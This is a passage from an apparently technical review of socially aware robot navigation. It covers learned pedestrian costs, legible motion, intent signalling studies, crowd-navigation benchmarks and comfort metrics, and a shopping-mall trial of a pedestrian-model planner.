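It is also unclear how closely the weights describe individual pedestrians. The method learns one set for each role in the game, so if the westbound role combines five walkers, its weights describe a typical westbound walker. Chandra and colleagues don't publish the weights, so readers can't tell how much they differed.

### A hurried walker and a cautious one

Truly individual weights could still be useful for comfort. In the earlier two-path example, the wide path reduces closeness by 3 and adds 1 m. Suppose two walkers both have a weight of 0.8 on closeness, but the weight on length is 1 for a cautious walker and 3 for a hurried one. The cautious walker takes the wide path 80% of the time and would walk up to 2.4 m further to use it. The hurried walker takes it 35% of the time and would walk at most 0.8 m further.

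Both walkers give closeness the same weight. The hurried one comes closer to people because time matters more to them, and might be just as unhappy as the other if a robot passed at half a metre. A robot that took the hurried walker's route as a sign of what people tolerate would learn to pass as close as someone in a hurry does.

Separating the two motives takes more evidence than a robot usually gets. A passer-by is in view for a few seconds and may make only one clear choice, which many pairs of weights can explain. The inferred weights also depend on how consistently a person chooses. Doubling both of the cautious walker's weights leaves the acceptable detour at 2.4 m but raises the share of wide paths from 80% to 94%. Mehr and colleagues assume for simplicity that everyone is equally random, so a very consistent walker would seem to care more about everything. A repair that changes the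 modelled randomness could further distort comparisons between people.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MA-UITD*, found different rewards for leaders and followers among foraging animals, using features common to all of them and separate preferences for each. They claim only that these rewards are compatible with the behaviour, because different incentives can produce similar actions. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) offers a compromise between one shared cost and one for each individual. It groups demonstrators with similar preferences and learns weights for each group, along with hard constraints that everyone shares. In a crowd, the shared constraint might be to avoid collisions, while the groups might differ in how much they hurry.

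A robot that knows nothing about the people it is passing should copy the cautious walker's trade-off. Keeping too far away usually delays the robot by a few seconds, while coming too close makes someone else uncomfortable. The operator can decide how urgent the robot's task is, but urgency is not evidence that people mind closeness less. An overly cautious robot, such as one that waits at every doorway, can hold up the people behind it. The cautious walker may also have been protecting only their own space, so the weights in their trade-off are a provisional guide to what others want.

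A planner that uses individual weights to predict how pedestrians move will predict that someone it identifies as cautious will step aside, and it may plan to take the space they leave. The people who most dislike closeness would then have to give way most often. To prevent this, the robot's own cost function would have to include the trouble it causes pedestrians.

Comparing prediction errors doesn't show which walker a robot should copy, because each walker's own weights predict that walker best. A model with separate weights can forecast both the hurried walker and the cautious one accurately, but the robot still has to choose how to move. If most people at an intersection are late for class, a single cost fitted to them will predict well and make the robot hurry too, even if everyone there would prefer it to keep its distance.

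## Legibility: a robot that shows people what it will do

A robot in a crowd has to work out what each pedestrian intends to do, and the pedestrians have to work out what the robot will do. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that affect how easily people can do this. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently.

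### Two paths down a corridor

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, assume that observers expect a robot to be efficient, which means keeping some cost C low. The predictable path to a goal is the one with the lowest C. To measure legibility, they calculate how probable each goal G seems to an observer once the robot has moved from its start S to a point Q:

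P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) · exp(−C(path so far) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

V_G(Q) is the lowest cost of getting from Q to G, and P(G) is how probable the goal seemed beforehand. This is the maximum entropy model again, except that the observer already knows the cost and infers the goal. A path's legibility score is the average probability the observer gives the true goal along the way, with earlier moments counting for more.

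Suppose a robot and a pedestrian are approaching each other along the middle of a corridor and will meet 6 m ahead of the robot. By then the robot must be half a metre left or right of the centre line, and it will pass on the right. Let C be 20 times the path length in metres, so each extra 5 cm makes a path about 2.7 times less likely.

| Path | Distance from centre line after 2 m | Total length | Probability of "right" after 2 m |
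|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable: straight to the passing point | 0.17 m | 6.02 m | 70% |
| Legible: move over first, then go straight on | 0.50 m | 6.06 m | 92% |

The legible path is only 4 cm longer, but it lets the pedestrian be fairly sure much sooner which side the robot will pass on. It is also less predictable. A pedestrian who already knew that the robot would pass on the right would consider this path less than half as likely as the direct one.

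The efficient path and the legible path differ only because the pedestrian wants to know which side the robot will pass on. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) point out in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* that if the robot's possible goals are the two ends of the corridor, the efficient path is also the most legible.

A planner that maximises legibility alone may exaggerate its motion without limit, so Dragan and Srinivasa put a ceiling on C. In *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), they found that exaggeration made the robot's goal clearer up to such a limit, but that beyond it observers became confused and less confident.

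The researchers also recruited 432 people online to watch videos of a moving dot, a robot called HERB and a human, each reaching for one of two objects. The legible movements scored 6.75 on a combined measure of how quickly and correctly people identified the goal, compared with 5.73 for the predictable ones. The predictable movements matched people's expectations better, by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. Both effects were small, and HERB's supposedly predictable movement matched expectations no better than its legible one. When they asked five other people how HERB would reach for the object, each described a different movement, and one thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object.

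To produce predictable or legible motion, a planner therefore needs a model of what people expect of that particular robot. Pedestrian tracks show how people walk, which may be a poor guide to how they expect a wheelchair to drive.

### What position tracks leave out

A robot that minimises a cost learned from pedestrians will at best be predictable. Pedestrians may sometimes move over early to show others which side they have chosen, and their tracks would include this. But none of the features described so far measures what other people can infer, so the fitted cost would have to account for the early move in some other way, perhaps as a stronger dislike of closeness.

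Other signals, such as gaze and gait, don't appear in position tracks. *Task-related gaze control in human crowd navigation* describes eye-tracking studies in which people turned their eyes and head first when they changed direction. People also tended to pass an oncoming virtual pedestrian on the side that pedestrian wasn't looking towards. *Waist rotation angle as indicator of probable human collision-avoidance direction* cites work by Tomizawa and Shibata, who found that a robot meeting a pedestrian head-on reduces the risk of collision by avoiding them on the side opposite their landing foot.

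Hart, Mirsky and colleagues (2019), in *Unclogging Our Arteries*, tested the effect of gaze in a busy university hallway in Texas. Two researchers walked straight towards pedestrians, looking either the way they meant to go or the opposite way. A third recorded collisions, brushes and last-moment sidesteps. These conflicts occurred in 30% of the 43 encounters where gaze matched direction and in 49% of the 73 where it was misleading. The difference only just reached statistical significance, and the researcher recording the conflicts could presumably see where the other two were looking.

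Two of these encounters could have had identical position tracks until the moment of conflict, so IRL trained only on those tracks couldn't learn that gaze made the difference. A robot without a head couldn't reproduce the signal anyway. But the experiment compared helpful gaze with misleading gaze, so it doesn't show how much a robot loses by giving no gaze signal.

Hart and colleagues then fitted a wheeled robot with a screen showing a virtual head. The head turned towards the side the robot was about to move to, although the robot didn't use it to see. People interpreted this more easily than a flashing turn signal.

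### Learning how people respond to a robot

*Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication* (Che, Okamura and Sadigh, 2018) presents a planner that chooses both how the robot moves and whether it sends a signal. The planner uses IRL to predict how people will respond to the robot, while the robot's own reward is hand-written.

The training data came from four people who walked back and forth across a room while a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, crossed their path. Each person made 64 crossings in which the robot slowed down to yield and 64 in which it ignored them, and always knew which to expect. Maximum entropy IRL learned separate feature weights for the two situations. The features were speed, acceleration, distance to the goal, and closeness to obstacles, to the robot and to the area in front of it. Che and colleagues included that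 area because people avoided cutting in front of the robot, especially when they thought it had priority. On crossings withheld from training, the model predicted people's paths better than a social force model the group had used before.

Outside the laboratory people don't know what the robot intends, so the model also estimates what they believe:

P(intention | movement, signal) ∝ P(movement | intention) · P(signal | intention) · P(intention)

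Che and colleagues wrote this part by hand. They assume that people expect a yielding robot not to head towards them, and a robot with priority to keep to its normal speed. A signal has a strong effect at first, which then fades. If the person has no other evidence, the probability they give to the signalled intention t seconds later is

(A·exp(−t/M) + 1) / (A·exp(−t/M) + 2)

where A sets the signal's initial strength and M how long it lasts. With A at 18, the probability starts at 95% and falls to 65% when t is three times M. The model assumes that people act in proportion to their belief, so someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that the robot will yield goes first 80% of the time.

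The planner looks three seconds ahead. Its reward has four parts:

- the robot's progress and effort
- the person's progress and effort
- the distance between them
- a fixed penalty for each signal, because too many would distract or annoy people

Che and colleagues call the part about the person "human comfort", but progress and effort are closer to non-disruption than to reported comfort. (The published formula adds up the robot's effort there instead of the person's, presumably by mistake.)

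For each possible signal, and for no signal, the program finds the movement with the highest expected reward, then chooses the best combination of signal and movement. Suppose the robot is going to yield, and a person who doesn't realise this will stop, which lowers the reward by 2. If the person thinks there is a 50% chance that the robot will yield, the expected loss is 1. A signal that raises the chance to 95% reduces the expected loss to 0.1, so it is worth sending if the penalty for signalling is 0.5. If the robot's movement has already made the person 90% sure, the expected loss is only 0.2. The same signal would make the person about 99% sure, which reduces the loss by about 0.19, less than the penalty, so the program doesn't send it.

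The robot moves legibly even though its reward contains no term for legibility, because slowing down early makes the person more likely to believe that the robot will yield, and so more likely to keep walking. In simulation, the planner signalled only from starting positions where it was unclear who would cross first. The simulated person followed a fixed path whatever the robot did, so the simulation could check the planner's behaviour but not whether the signals helped anyone.

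### Movement, vibrations or both

In the user study, twelve people aged 23 to 33 walked across a room while doing mental arithmetic, and the TurtleBot crossed their path at right angles. Each person made 20 crossings with each of three planners. The first avoided collisions without predicting the person's response, the second used planned movement, and the third combined planned movement with vibrations from a wearable device. Three short pulses meant that the robot would yield, and one long vibration meant that it would go first.

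Everyone learned what the vibrations meant beforehand. During the first ten crossings with each planner, the researchers also revealed the robot's intention after each one. They analysed only the last ten crossings, judging understanding by whether people passed in front of the robot when it meant to yield and behind it when it didn't.

| Measure | Collision avoidance | Planned movement | Movement and vibrations |
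|---|---|---|---|
| Passed in front, robot yielding | 33% | 72% | 94% |
| Passed in front, robot going first | 55% | 50% | 11% |
| Path length, robot yielding | 6.79 m | 6.62 m | 6.42 m |
| Path length, robot going first | 6.91 m | 6.68 m | 6.64 m |
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 3.33 | 4.58 | 6.58 |

When the robot was yielding, planned movement produced most of the improvement in understanding. When it was going first, movement made almost no difference, and the improvement came with the vibrations. This makes sense because slowing down is noticeable, while a robot that keeps going looks much the same whether it is claiming priority or hasn't detected the person.

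The savings in effort were small, at 27 to 37 cm on walks of nearly 7 m. Planned movement alone achieved most of the saving when the robot went first, but when the robot yielded, only planned movement combined with vibrations was significantly better than collision avoidance. Trust rose by 1.25 points with planned movement and by another 2 points with the vibrations, and both increases were significant.

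So movement and signals both contributed. But the study didn't test vibrations with ordinary movement, so it can't show whether the vibrations would have worked as well without the planning. The trust score came from a single question, which Che and colleagues call exploratory, and they didn't ask about comfort.

Planned movement worked better for some people than for others. Bolder walkers soon discovered that the robot would slow down for them. Timid walkers hung back, and because the planner reacts to what people do, the robot sometimes didn't slow down even when it was meant to give them priority. They therefore had less chance to learn that it would yield.

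### Later tests in hallways and on video

Goyal and colleagues more recently tested movement without explicit signals. In the first of two studies, 45 people walked back and forth along a hallway 2 m wide, meeting a slow wheeled robot head-on each time. The robot used five planners. In the table, a conflict counts as settled once the robot and the person would pass at least 0.8 m apart if both kept their current velocities.

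| Intention expressed by the robot's movement | Competence, 1 to 9 | Discomfort, 1 to 9 | Conflict settled before closest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None in particular | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 s |
| Destination | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 s |
| Passing side, chosen at random | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 s |
| Passing side the person seemed to be leaving free | 5.66 | 2.30 | 1.16 s |
| Passing side already emerging | 5.75 | 2.52 | 1.63 s |

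This partly confirms Che and colleagues' result for movement. People rated the two planners that adapted to them as more competent than the plain one, and changed speed less abruptly when the robot used either of them. But neither adaptive planner caused significantly less discomfort than the plain one, and people were no more likely to say that they could quickly tell where the robot was heading.

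A robot can also make its intention clear without making people comfortable. The planner that chose a side at random settled conflicts about as early as the one that took the side left free, but people found it significantly more uncomfortable. Some complained that it didn't adapt to the way they walked.

Goyal and colleagues interpret early settlement to mean that people understood the robot sooner. But a robot that moves aside early can settle a conflict even if the person doesn't notice. In the second study, another 45 people listened to a recording and answered questions on a phone as they walked. The adaptive planners still settled conflicts earlier than the plain one, although people's ratings of the planners no longer differed. This is consistent with the robot helping partly by getting out of the way.

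Two other studies support the use of explicit signals, though they mostly tested onlookers. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) showed videos of a four-legged robot to 210 people online and asked what it would do next. About 14% of answers were right with no signal, 44% with expressive body movements, 58% with lights, 82% with speech and 88% with text. Adding a second matching signal didn't improve on the best single ones. Unlike in Che and colleagues' study, differences in trust were not significant, perhaps because viewers of a ten-second video had nothing at stake.

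Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026), in *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, compared a strip of lights with a small humanoid mounted on a mobile robot. When the humanoid looked and pointed toward a turn and announced it aloud, 77% of answers identified the turn, compared with 33% for the lights. Across all the messages tested, people watching videos online interpreted 65% correctly, while museum visitors watching the real robot interpreted 35% correctly. Video studies therefore probably overestimate how well signals work in person.

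Signals also have practical limits. Everyone in a corridor can hear a robot announce a turn, including people it doesn't concern, and a vibration reaches only someone wearing the device. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends that robots rely mainly on movement, and explicitly yield or ask for clarification when movement leaves their intention unclear. Che and colleagues' planner similarly signals only at ambiguous crossings. A cost function learned from pedestrians could guide such a robot's ordinary movement, but learning when to signal would require recordings of people responding to signals, which Che and colleagues' training data did not include.

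## Crowd-navigation benchmarks and what they count as comfort

Che and colleagues compared three planners over 720 crossings by real people. Few researchers can do that after every change to a reward, so they mostly test on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scenes with fixed metrics. *SocNavBench* (Biswas, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes the ideal test that a benchmark approximates, which is to run a robot through crowds in many real places, thousands of times, and ask everyone it met to rate the experience. A benchmark replaces the crowds with recorded or simulated pedestrians and the ratings with formulas.

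### Pedestrians who never react

SocNavBench replays pedestrian tracks from the ETH and UCY recordings. Its 33 episodes last up to a minute each and contain 44 pedestrians on average. Baghi and Dudek's agent replaced a recorded pedestrian, so it could move through the space that person had occupied. SocNavBench adds its robot to the full crowd, which leaves no such space. The pedestrians keep to their recorded tracks even if the robot drives into them.

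Biswas and colleagues assume that people preferred the paths they took, so they judge a robot to be navigating badly if it would have made people deviate from those paths. They think this is reasonable on a wide pavement, or for a laundry robot in a hospital, which should give way to nurses and patients. It is less reasonable in a supermarket aisle, where someone walking down the middle normally steps aside for anybody coming the other way.

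The assumption affects which planners do well. A planner based on the social force model completed 32 of the 33 episodes without hitting anyone. SA-CADRL, a neural-network planner developed among agents that all followed its own policy, completed 18, and a planner that ignored pedestrians completed 9. SA-CADRL stopped and turned away from people but didn't make room if they kept coming. A robot that had learned to expect cooperation, like the Freiburg wheelchair, might fail for a similar reason, even if it did well in a corridor where people do cooperate.

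Replaying a recorded crowd can show whether a learned reward keeps a robot clear of the paths people actually took, but not how people would respond to the robot. If the reward was learned from ETH or UCY tracks, the researcher also has to keep the test scenes out of the training data.

### Simulated people who react

Other benchmarks calculate people's movements as the robot drives. Kabir and Mysorewala (2025), in *Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots*, find that CrowdNav is the most popular simulator in reinforcement-learning papers on social navigation. Its simulated pedestrians follow either the social force model or ORCA, the controller that steered Kathuria and colleagues' robot. SEAN 2.0, which runs in a game engine, can move pedestrians using social forces or replayed tracks. The Arena series has also used social forces, and Escudero-Jiménez, Pérez-Higueras and colleagues (2025),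 in *HuNavSim 2.0*, report that Arena 4.0 simulates people with an earlier version of HuNavSim.

*HuNavSim* (Pérez-Higueras, Otero and colleagues, 2023) describes that earlier version, which gives people six possible reactions to a robot. Regular people treat it as another pedestrian, and impassive ones treat it as an obstacle. Surprised people stop and look at it, while scared ones keep well away. Curious people walk up to it and lose interest after 30 seconds, and threatening ones block its path for 40 seconds. Version 2.0 can also vary the social-force settings from person to person.

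Researchers can use these reactions to test a learned reward in situations that ordinary tracks rarely contain. But the programmer decides how many people are curious or scared, so researchers can't tell from a good average score how the robot would do in a particular station or hospital. *SocialNav* (2025) has more realistic scenery, with nine reconstructed parks, streets, offices and campus areas, but its simulated people appear at random. The scenery helps test a robot's cameras, but it doesn't make people's reactions more realistic.

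A planner may also use the same model of pedestrian movement as the simulator it is tested in. One of the planners that Pérez-Higueras and colleagues tested predicts people's movements with the social force model, which HuNavSim also uses to move its simulated pedestrians. The planner's forecasts are therefore likely to be better in HuNavSim than among real pedestrians. The researchers present the experiment only as a comparison of planners under that model.

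### Recorded robot drives

The SCAND dataset contains 8.7 hours of people driving two robots by remote control, indoors and outdoors, over a total of 25 miles. That is about ten times as much driving as Kim and Pineau had from their expert. The recordings include the drivers' joystick commands and the robots' camera and laser data, so a program can learn from both.

These drives show people reacting to an actual robot, which the ETH and UCY tracks don't. A researcher can also check whether a learned reward favours the driver's path in a recording withheld from training. But if the reward favours another path, nobody knows how the people nearby would have reacted. Kabir and Mysorewala's description of the driving as socially compliant refers to the operators' style, not to ratings by the people they passed.

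### Scores for closeness

The simplest comfort score is the minimum distance,

d_min = the smallest ‖x_robot(t) − x_i(t)‖ over all times t and people i

The minimum distance to any pedestrian during a run depends on a single moment, so a robot that brushes past one person gets the same score as one that brushes past twenty. Some benchmarks instead average the distance to the closest person over the whole run, but a long stretch of empty corridor can then hide a near miss.

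Another score uses Hall's zones:

share of zone k = time with the nearest person in zone k / total time

*Metrics vs Surveys* (Trepella, Martini and colleagues, 2025) counts it as better for a robot to spend less time in people's intimate and personal zones and more time in their social zone. On the social-zone measure, a robot that stays 2 m from people does better than one that stays 5 m away.

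Neither score depends on who approached whom. In one HuNavSim test, the robot spent 45% to 58% of its time in a threatening person's intimate zone, depending on the planner. The person caused this by repeatedly walking in front of the robot, but the score would have been the same if the robot had pursued the person.

Intrusion scores are about where people are going:

intrusion ratio = time steps the robot spends in someone's future path / all time steps

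Kabir and Mysorewala list a companion score, the average distance to the nearest person during intrusions. This score can be misleading on its own, because a robot that intrudes once at 0.6 m scores worse than one that intrudes twenty times at 0.9 m. The ratio also depends on where the future path comes from. If it is the path the person actually took, the ratio does not count an intrusion that the person avoided by swerving early.

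SocNavBench combines distance with time to collision, which assumes that nobody changes velocity, as τ does in Gonon and Billard's cost. A robot following a group closely is a short distance away but has a long time to collision, and Biswas and colleagues consider this less disruptive than cutting across in front of someone.

### Social work

Social work is a score based on the social force model. Trepella, Martini and colleagues define it as

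SW = W_r + Σᵢ W_p,i

W_r adds up the strength of the forces on the robot from people and obstacles along its path. W_p,i adds up the strength of the force that the robot exerts on person i while that person is within 5 m. These forces are calculated from distance, speed and direction rather than measured or reported by pedestrians, so the score relies on Helbing and Molnár's untested assumption that repulsion reflects discomfort.

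Because of the obstacle term, a robot's social work could go up when it keeps close to the wall to leave people more room. Doing so reduces the forces between the robot and people but increases the force from the wall.

Planners can also use social work as a cost. *Adaptive Social Force Window Planner with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds it to the dynamic window approach, and some planners in Trepella and colleagues' RESONATE test bed also use it. These planners have an advantage when researchers compare planners by social work.

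### One encounter, two rankings

Someone is standing in a corridor. Robot A drives past at 1 m/s and comes within 0.5 m. Robot B drives past at 0.5 m/s and stays at least 1 m away. Suppose the force between robot and person is exp(−x), where x is the distance in metres, and that direction and walls make no difference. Taking a reading every second, from 2 m before the person to 2 m beyond, gives these sums:

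A: 0.13 + 0.33 + 0.61 + 0.33 + 0.13 ≈ 1.5

B: 0.11 + 0.16 + 0.24 + 0.33 + 0.37 + 0.33 + 0.24 + 0.16 + 0.11 ≈ 2.1

The force acts equally on the robot and the person, so social work is twice each sum.

| Score | Robot A | Robot B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum distance | 0.5 m | 1.0 m | B |
| Total social work | 3.0 | 4.1 | A |
| Social work per reading | 0.61 | 0.46 | B |
| Readings within 1.2 m | 3 of 5 | 3 of 9 | B |

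Robot B exerts a weaker force for longer. It scores better on minimum distance and worse on total social work, but better again if the researcher divides social work by the number of readings. Trepella, Martini and colleagues calculate both a total and an average per second, while *Navigating the Crowd* (2026) uses an average per step. These calculations can't show whether the person in the corridor would prefer a robot to pass close and quickly or further away and slowly.

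The same thing happened with two of the planners in HuNavSim. One adds a cost around each person that depends on distance and orientation, and the other adds social work. The table gives averages over ten runs, first with two people walking towards the robot and then with four crossing its path.

| Test and planner | Minimum distance | Time in intimate zone | Time in personal zone | Social work |
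|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing, distance cost | 0.90 m | 0% | 5.8% | 1.89 |
| Passing, social-work cost | 0.55 m | 0% | 14.7% | 0.98 |
| Crossing, distance cost | 0.21 m | 14.6% | 25.2% | 2.20 |
| Crossing, social-work cost | 0.49 m | 1.6% | 44.9% | 0.88 |

In the passing test, each planner scored best on the kind of measure it was built to improve. The crossing test is better evidence for the social-work planner, because there it also kept more distance from people. Several people sometimes came close to the robot at once in that test, and the distance-based planner then had high costs on every side and kept driving towards its goal.

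### Whether people changed their speed or path

The direct measure of whether a robot disrupts people is how much their speed or path changes. HuNavSim records people's average speed, which in the passing test was 0.47 m/s with a plain dynamic window planner, 0.44 m/s with the distance cost and 0.34 m/s with the social-work cost. The planner with the lowest social work seems to have slowed people down the most.

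But its runs also took the longest, 35.7 seconds compared with 25.5 for the plain planner. Multiplying speed by time gives about 12 m in all three cases, so people probably walked the same distance and then stood still until the robot finished. Comparing average speeds is fair only if they cover the same part of everyone's walk.

*Evaluating Robot Influence on Pedestrian Behavior Models for Crowd Simulation and Benchmarking* (Agrawal, Dengler and Bennewitz, 2024) simulates the same scene twice, once with a force that pushes people away from the robot and once without it. It then measures the difference between each person's two paths with the Fréchet distance. If two walkers joined by a cord each followed one of the paths, free to change speed but not to turn back, the Fréchet distance would be the length of the shortest cord that lets both reach the end.

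This measures changes in path but not in speed. If someone waits five seconds for the robot and then continues along the same line, the distance is zero. Agrawal and colleagues also record how long people take, which would reveal the delay.

Agrawal and colleagues estimated the force between pedestrians and a robot from recordings of people around a real one. It was about four times as strong as the force between pedestrians, which agrees with Vassallo and colleagues' finding that people are warier of robots than of each other. Including it reduced the average displacement error from 0.75 m to 0.59 m. But Agrawal and colleagues fitted the force to people whose paths the robot had affected, so their estimate may exaggerate how strongly a typical passer-by reacts.

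A change of path also doesn't show who avoided whom. Wenzel and Probst (2025) point out that the usual scores don't show whether two agents meeting head-on cooperated or one forced the other to evade. They propose one score for how intense the conflict was and another for who resolved it. These scores would have been useful in Gonon and Billard's corridor, where pedestrians adapted to the wheelchair more than it adapted to them.

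### Where discomfort begins

Zhou, Piao and colleagues (2025), in *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance*, use one threshold for training a robot and another for judging it. During training, the reward at each time step is

−0.1 + d/2 if the gap d is between 0 and 0.2 m

so the robot loses 0.05 at a gap of 0.1 m and nothing at 0.2 m or more. Hitting someone costs 0.25, and reaching the goal earns 1. When they evaluate the robot, however, they count a case of discomfort whenever it comes within 0.5 m without a collision. A robot that passes at 0.3 m therefore causes discomfort by their own definition, but the reward does nothing to discourage it.

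Both thresholds count only very small gaps as too close. Hall's intimate zone ends at 0.45 m and his personal zone at 1.2 m, so 0.2 m is well inside the intimate zone and 0.5 m is only 5 cm beyond it. A robot could pass everyone at 0.6 m without a single recorded case of discomfort. Strangers may not mind that, as some of the half-metre gaps in the Seville group's data might suggest, but a score that ignores everything beyond 0.5 m can't show whether they do.

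Papers also differ in where they measure distance from. Zhou and colleagues treat a negative distance as a collision, so they measure the gap between the edges of the robot and the person. Kim and Pineau measured between centres. If the robot and the person each have a radius of 0.3 m, a 0.5 m gap between their edges is 1.1 m between their centres, so readers need to know both sizes to compare the two papers' distances.

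Zhou and colleagues also combine five scores into one, weighting safety at 0.40, success at 0.25, comfort at 0.15, path smoothness at 0.12 and efficiency at 0.08. They give sensible reasons for putting safety first, but with these weights, going from the worst possible comfort score to the best would raise a robot's overall score by only 0.15.

### What researchers measure

Kabir and Mysorewala's survey compares more than 100 works on deep reinforcement learning for social navigation, published since 2017. They counted how often the papers used each score:

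| Score | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Success rate | 65% |
| Collision rate | 57% |
| Navigation time | 34% |
| Separation distance | 30% |
| Comfort or intrusion | 27% |
| Naturalness | 1.9% |

The survey's figures don't support its description of comfort scores as overwhelmingly common. At most 57% of the papers used either separation distance or a comfort or intrusion score, and that assumes no paper used both. Deviation from a path, the listed measure closest to non-disruption, appeared in only one or two papers.

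Most of these papers can therefore report whether the robot reached its goal, and many can report whether it hit anyone, but far fewer measured how it affected the people it passed. The survey covers reinforcement learning in general, so the shares may differ for IRL.

### What the 2025 guidelines ask for

Anthony Francis and thirty other researchers published the journal version of *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* in February 2025. Their gold standard is ratings from people who experience the robot directly. Because such ratings are expensive, they recommend first using calculated scores in simulation to eliminate bad planners, then surveying people with validated questions once a robot is reliable.

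Under the guidelines, researchers should also report the thresholds behind their scores and choose thresholds that suit the setting. They should report how results vary between runs as well as the average, since an average can hide a few frightening encounters. A benchmark should include a deliberately poor planner for comparison, such as one that drives straight ahead and stops at obstacles. As a rule of thumb, tests with real robots should include at least 30 trials.

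Another recommendation is to choose participants carefully. Some contributors had worked with robots that had a good safety record around their developers but then collided with visitors. The developers had probably learned, without realising it, to keep out of the robots' way. A test using only laboratory staff could therefore credit a planner with avoiding collisions that the staff themselves prevented.

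*Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* compares nine existing benchmarks, including SocNavBench, HuNavSim, Arena-Bench and one built on SEAN 2.0. All nine evaluate some kind of social behaviour, but only one, a protocol for experiments with real people, fully bases its evaluation on human data. Its questionnaire was also the only instrument being validated.

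## Feedback from people the robot passes: a mall trial and a robot taught by pushing

Two research groups used feedback from the people a robot was passing, not just calculated scores. One group asked people to rate two ways the robot avoided them. The other let people push the robot onto a path they preferred, and used IRL to learn from the corrected path.

### A pedestrian model in control of a robot

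In 2014, Shiomi, Zanlungo and colleagues used a pedestrian model to steer a robot through a Japanese shopping mall (*Towards a socially acceptable collision avoidance for a mobile robot*). They had seen people notice a robot late and jump aside, even though the robot was already on a collision-free path. They suspected that robots startle people by not avoiding them the way another pedestrian would.

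Their model is a version of the social force model in which repulsion depends on where two people are about to be. It assumes that both keep their current velocities, then finds the time t until they are closest and the distance d′ between them at that moment. The strength of the repulsion is

A · (v/t) · exp(−d′/B)

where v is the walker's speed, A sets the overall strength and B sets how quickly the force fades with distance. Suppose a robot and a pedestrian are 9 m apart, closing at 1.8 m/s, and will pass very near each other. They have five seconds left, and the force is already a fifth of what it will be with one second left. A force that depended only on their current distance would be practically zero at 9 m.

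To fit A and B, Shiomi and colleagues had 14 people walk towards the robot nine times each while it drove straight at them at 0.7 m/s. The participants were told that the robot would not avoid them. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best settings found so far, searched for the values that best reproduced the participants' paths. This method fits people's reactions directly, so it is not IRL, which would infer a reward that explains them.

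| Encounter | A | B | A · exp(−d′/B) at 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person avoiding a person | 1.13 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Person avoiding the robot | 0.62 | 1.07 | 0.24 |
| Setting used to steer the robot | 0.93 | 1.61 | 0.50 |

The first two rows nearly match at 1 m, a typical distance in these encounters, so people avoided the robot much as they would a person. The robot was slow to accelerate and couldn't sidestep, so with the fitted values it would not have fully followed the path the model calculated. The researchers therefore multiplied both values by 1.5.

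They compared the model with the time-varying dynamic window, an extension of the dynamic window approach that assumes people will keep moving at their current velocities. This method searches for the most efficient collision-free path without accounting for the distance people find comfortable. The robot also ran it as a backup safety check while the pedestrian model was steering.

### Ratings in a corridor and startled shoppers

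In the comfort test, 25 people each experienced both methods while walking towards the robot down a mall corridor from 18 m away. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how unobstructed their path was, how well they could keep their preferred speed, and the robot's overall behaviour. All three ratings were significantly higher with the pedestrian model.

The robot's average closest distance to people was 0.87 m with the pedestrian model and 0.76 m with the dynamic window. People's average walking speeds were almost identical, at 1.16 and 1.17 m/s, although they felt better able to keep their preferred speed with the pedestrian model. A benchmark that measured disruption by average speed would not have detected this difference. However, people swerved more when the dynamic window was steering the robot.

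The researchers then ran the robot among ordinary visitors for two hours with each method, sending it 27 times across part of a large corridor lined with shops and restaurants. Two coders watched the videos and marked an encounter as unsafe if the visitor seemed to feel in danger and abruptly changed speed or direction. They found six unsafe encounters out of 168 with the dynamic window and none out of 160 with the pedestrian model. In another scene, the robot using the dynamic window drove towards a group, which had to part to let it through.

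The visitors gave no ratings, so the evidence about comfort comes only from the 25 participants. The difference in startled visitors is statistically significant (p = 0.03), but it would not have been if there had been a single unsafe case with the pedestrian model. Even with no cases in 160 encounters, the true rate could be nearly 2%. The test also treats encounters as independent, although many visitors were in couples or families and one badly timed turn could startle several people at once. Still, the field trials favor the same model as the ratings.

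### Human-like avoidance or early avoidance

Shiomi and colleagues attribute these results to human-like movement. But with the pedestrian model, the robot also began to turn earlier, when the person was about 8 m away, and did most of the avoiding. With the dynamic window, it turned much later, and the person did most of the avoiding.

The calibration helps explain why the robot gave way so readily. Participants knew that the robot would not make room for them, so they did all the avoiding, which two pedestrians would usually share. A robot that copies them acts as if the person it meets won't step aside. Shiomi and colleagues acknowledge that a planner with rules about social distance could probably achieve a similar result. They didn't test one, so their experiment can't show whether people would be just as comfortable with any robot that moved over at 8 m.

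A small pilot study suggests that timing itself affects how safe people feel around a robot. In *Look Further* (2026), ten people stood in a corridor and imagined using a delivery service while a hidden operator controlled the robot. Abrupt avoidance at 2 or 4 m made them feel less safe, so the developers programmed the robot to start moving aside at 8 m. People generally gave the lowest ratings to a robot that simply stopped in front of them.

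When paths cross, stopping seems to be much more acceptable. *Comfortable crossing strategies for robots*, which reports experiments from Eindhoven, found that people were most comfortable when the robot stopped or kept to a straight path, and less comfortable when it changed direction. The paper concludes that predictability affects comfort more strongly than distance does. The mall robot's calibration and ratings came from head-on encounters, so they don't show whether people would be comfortable with its turns when paths cross.

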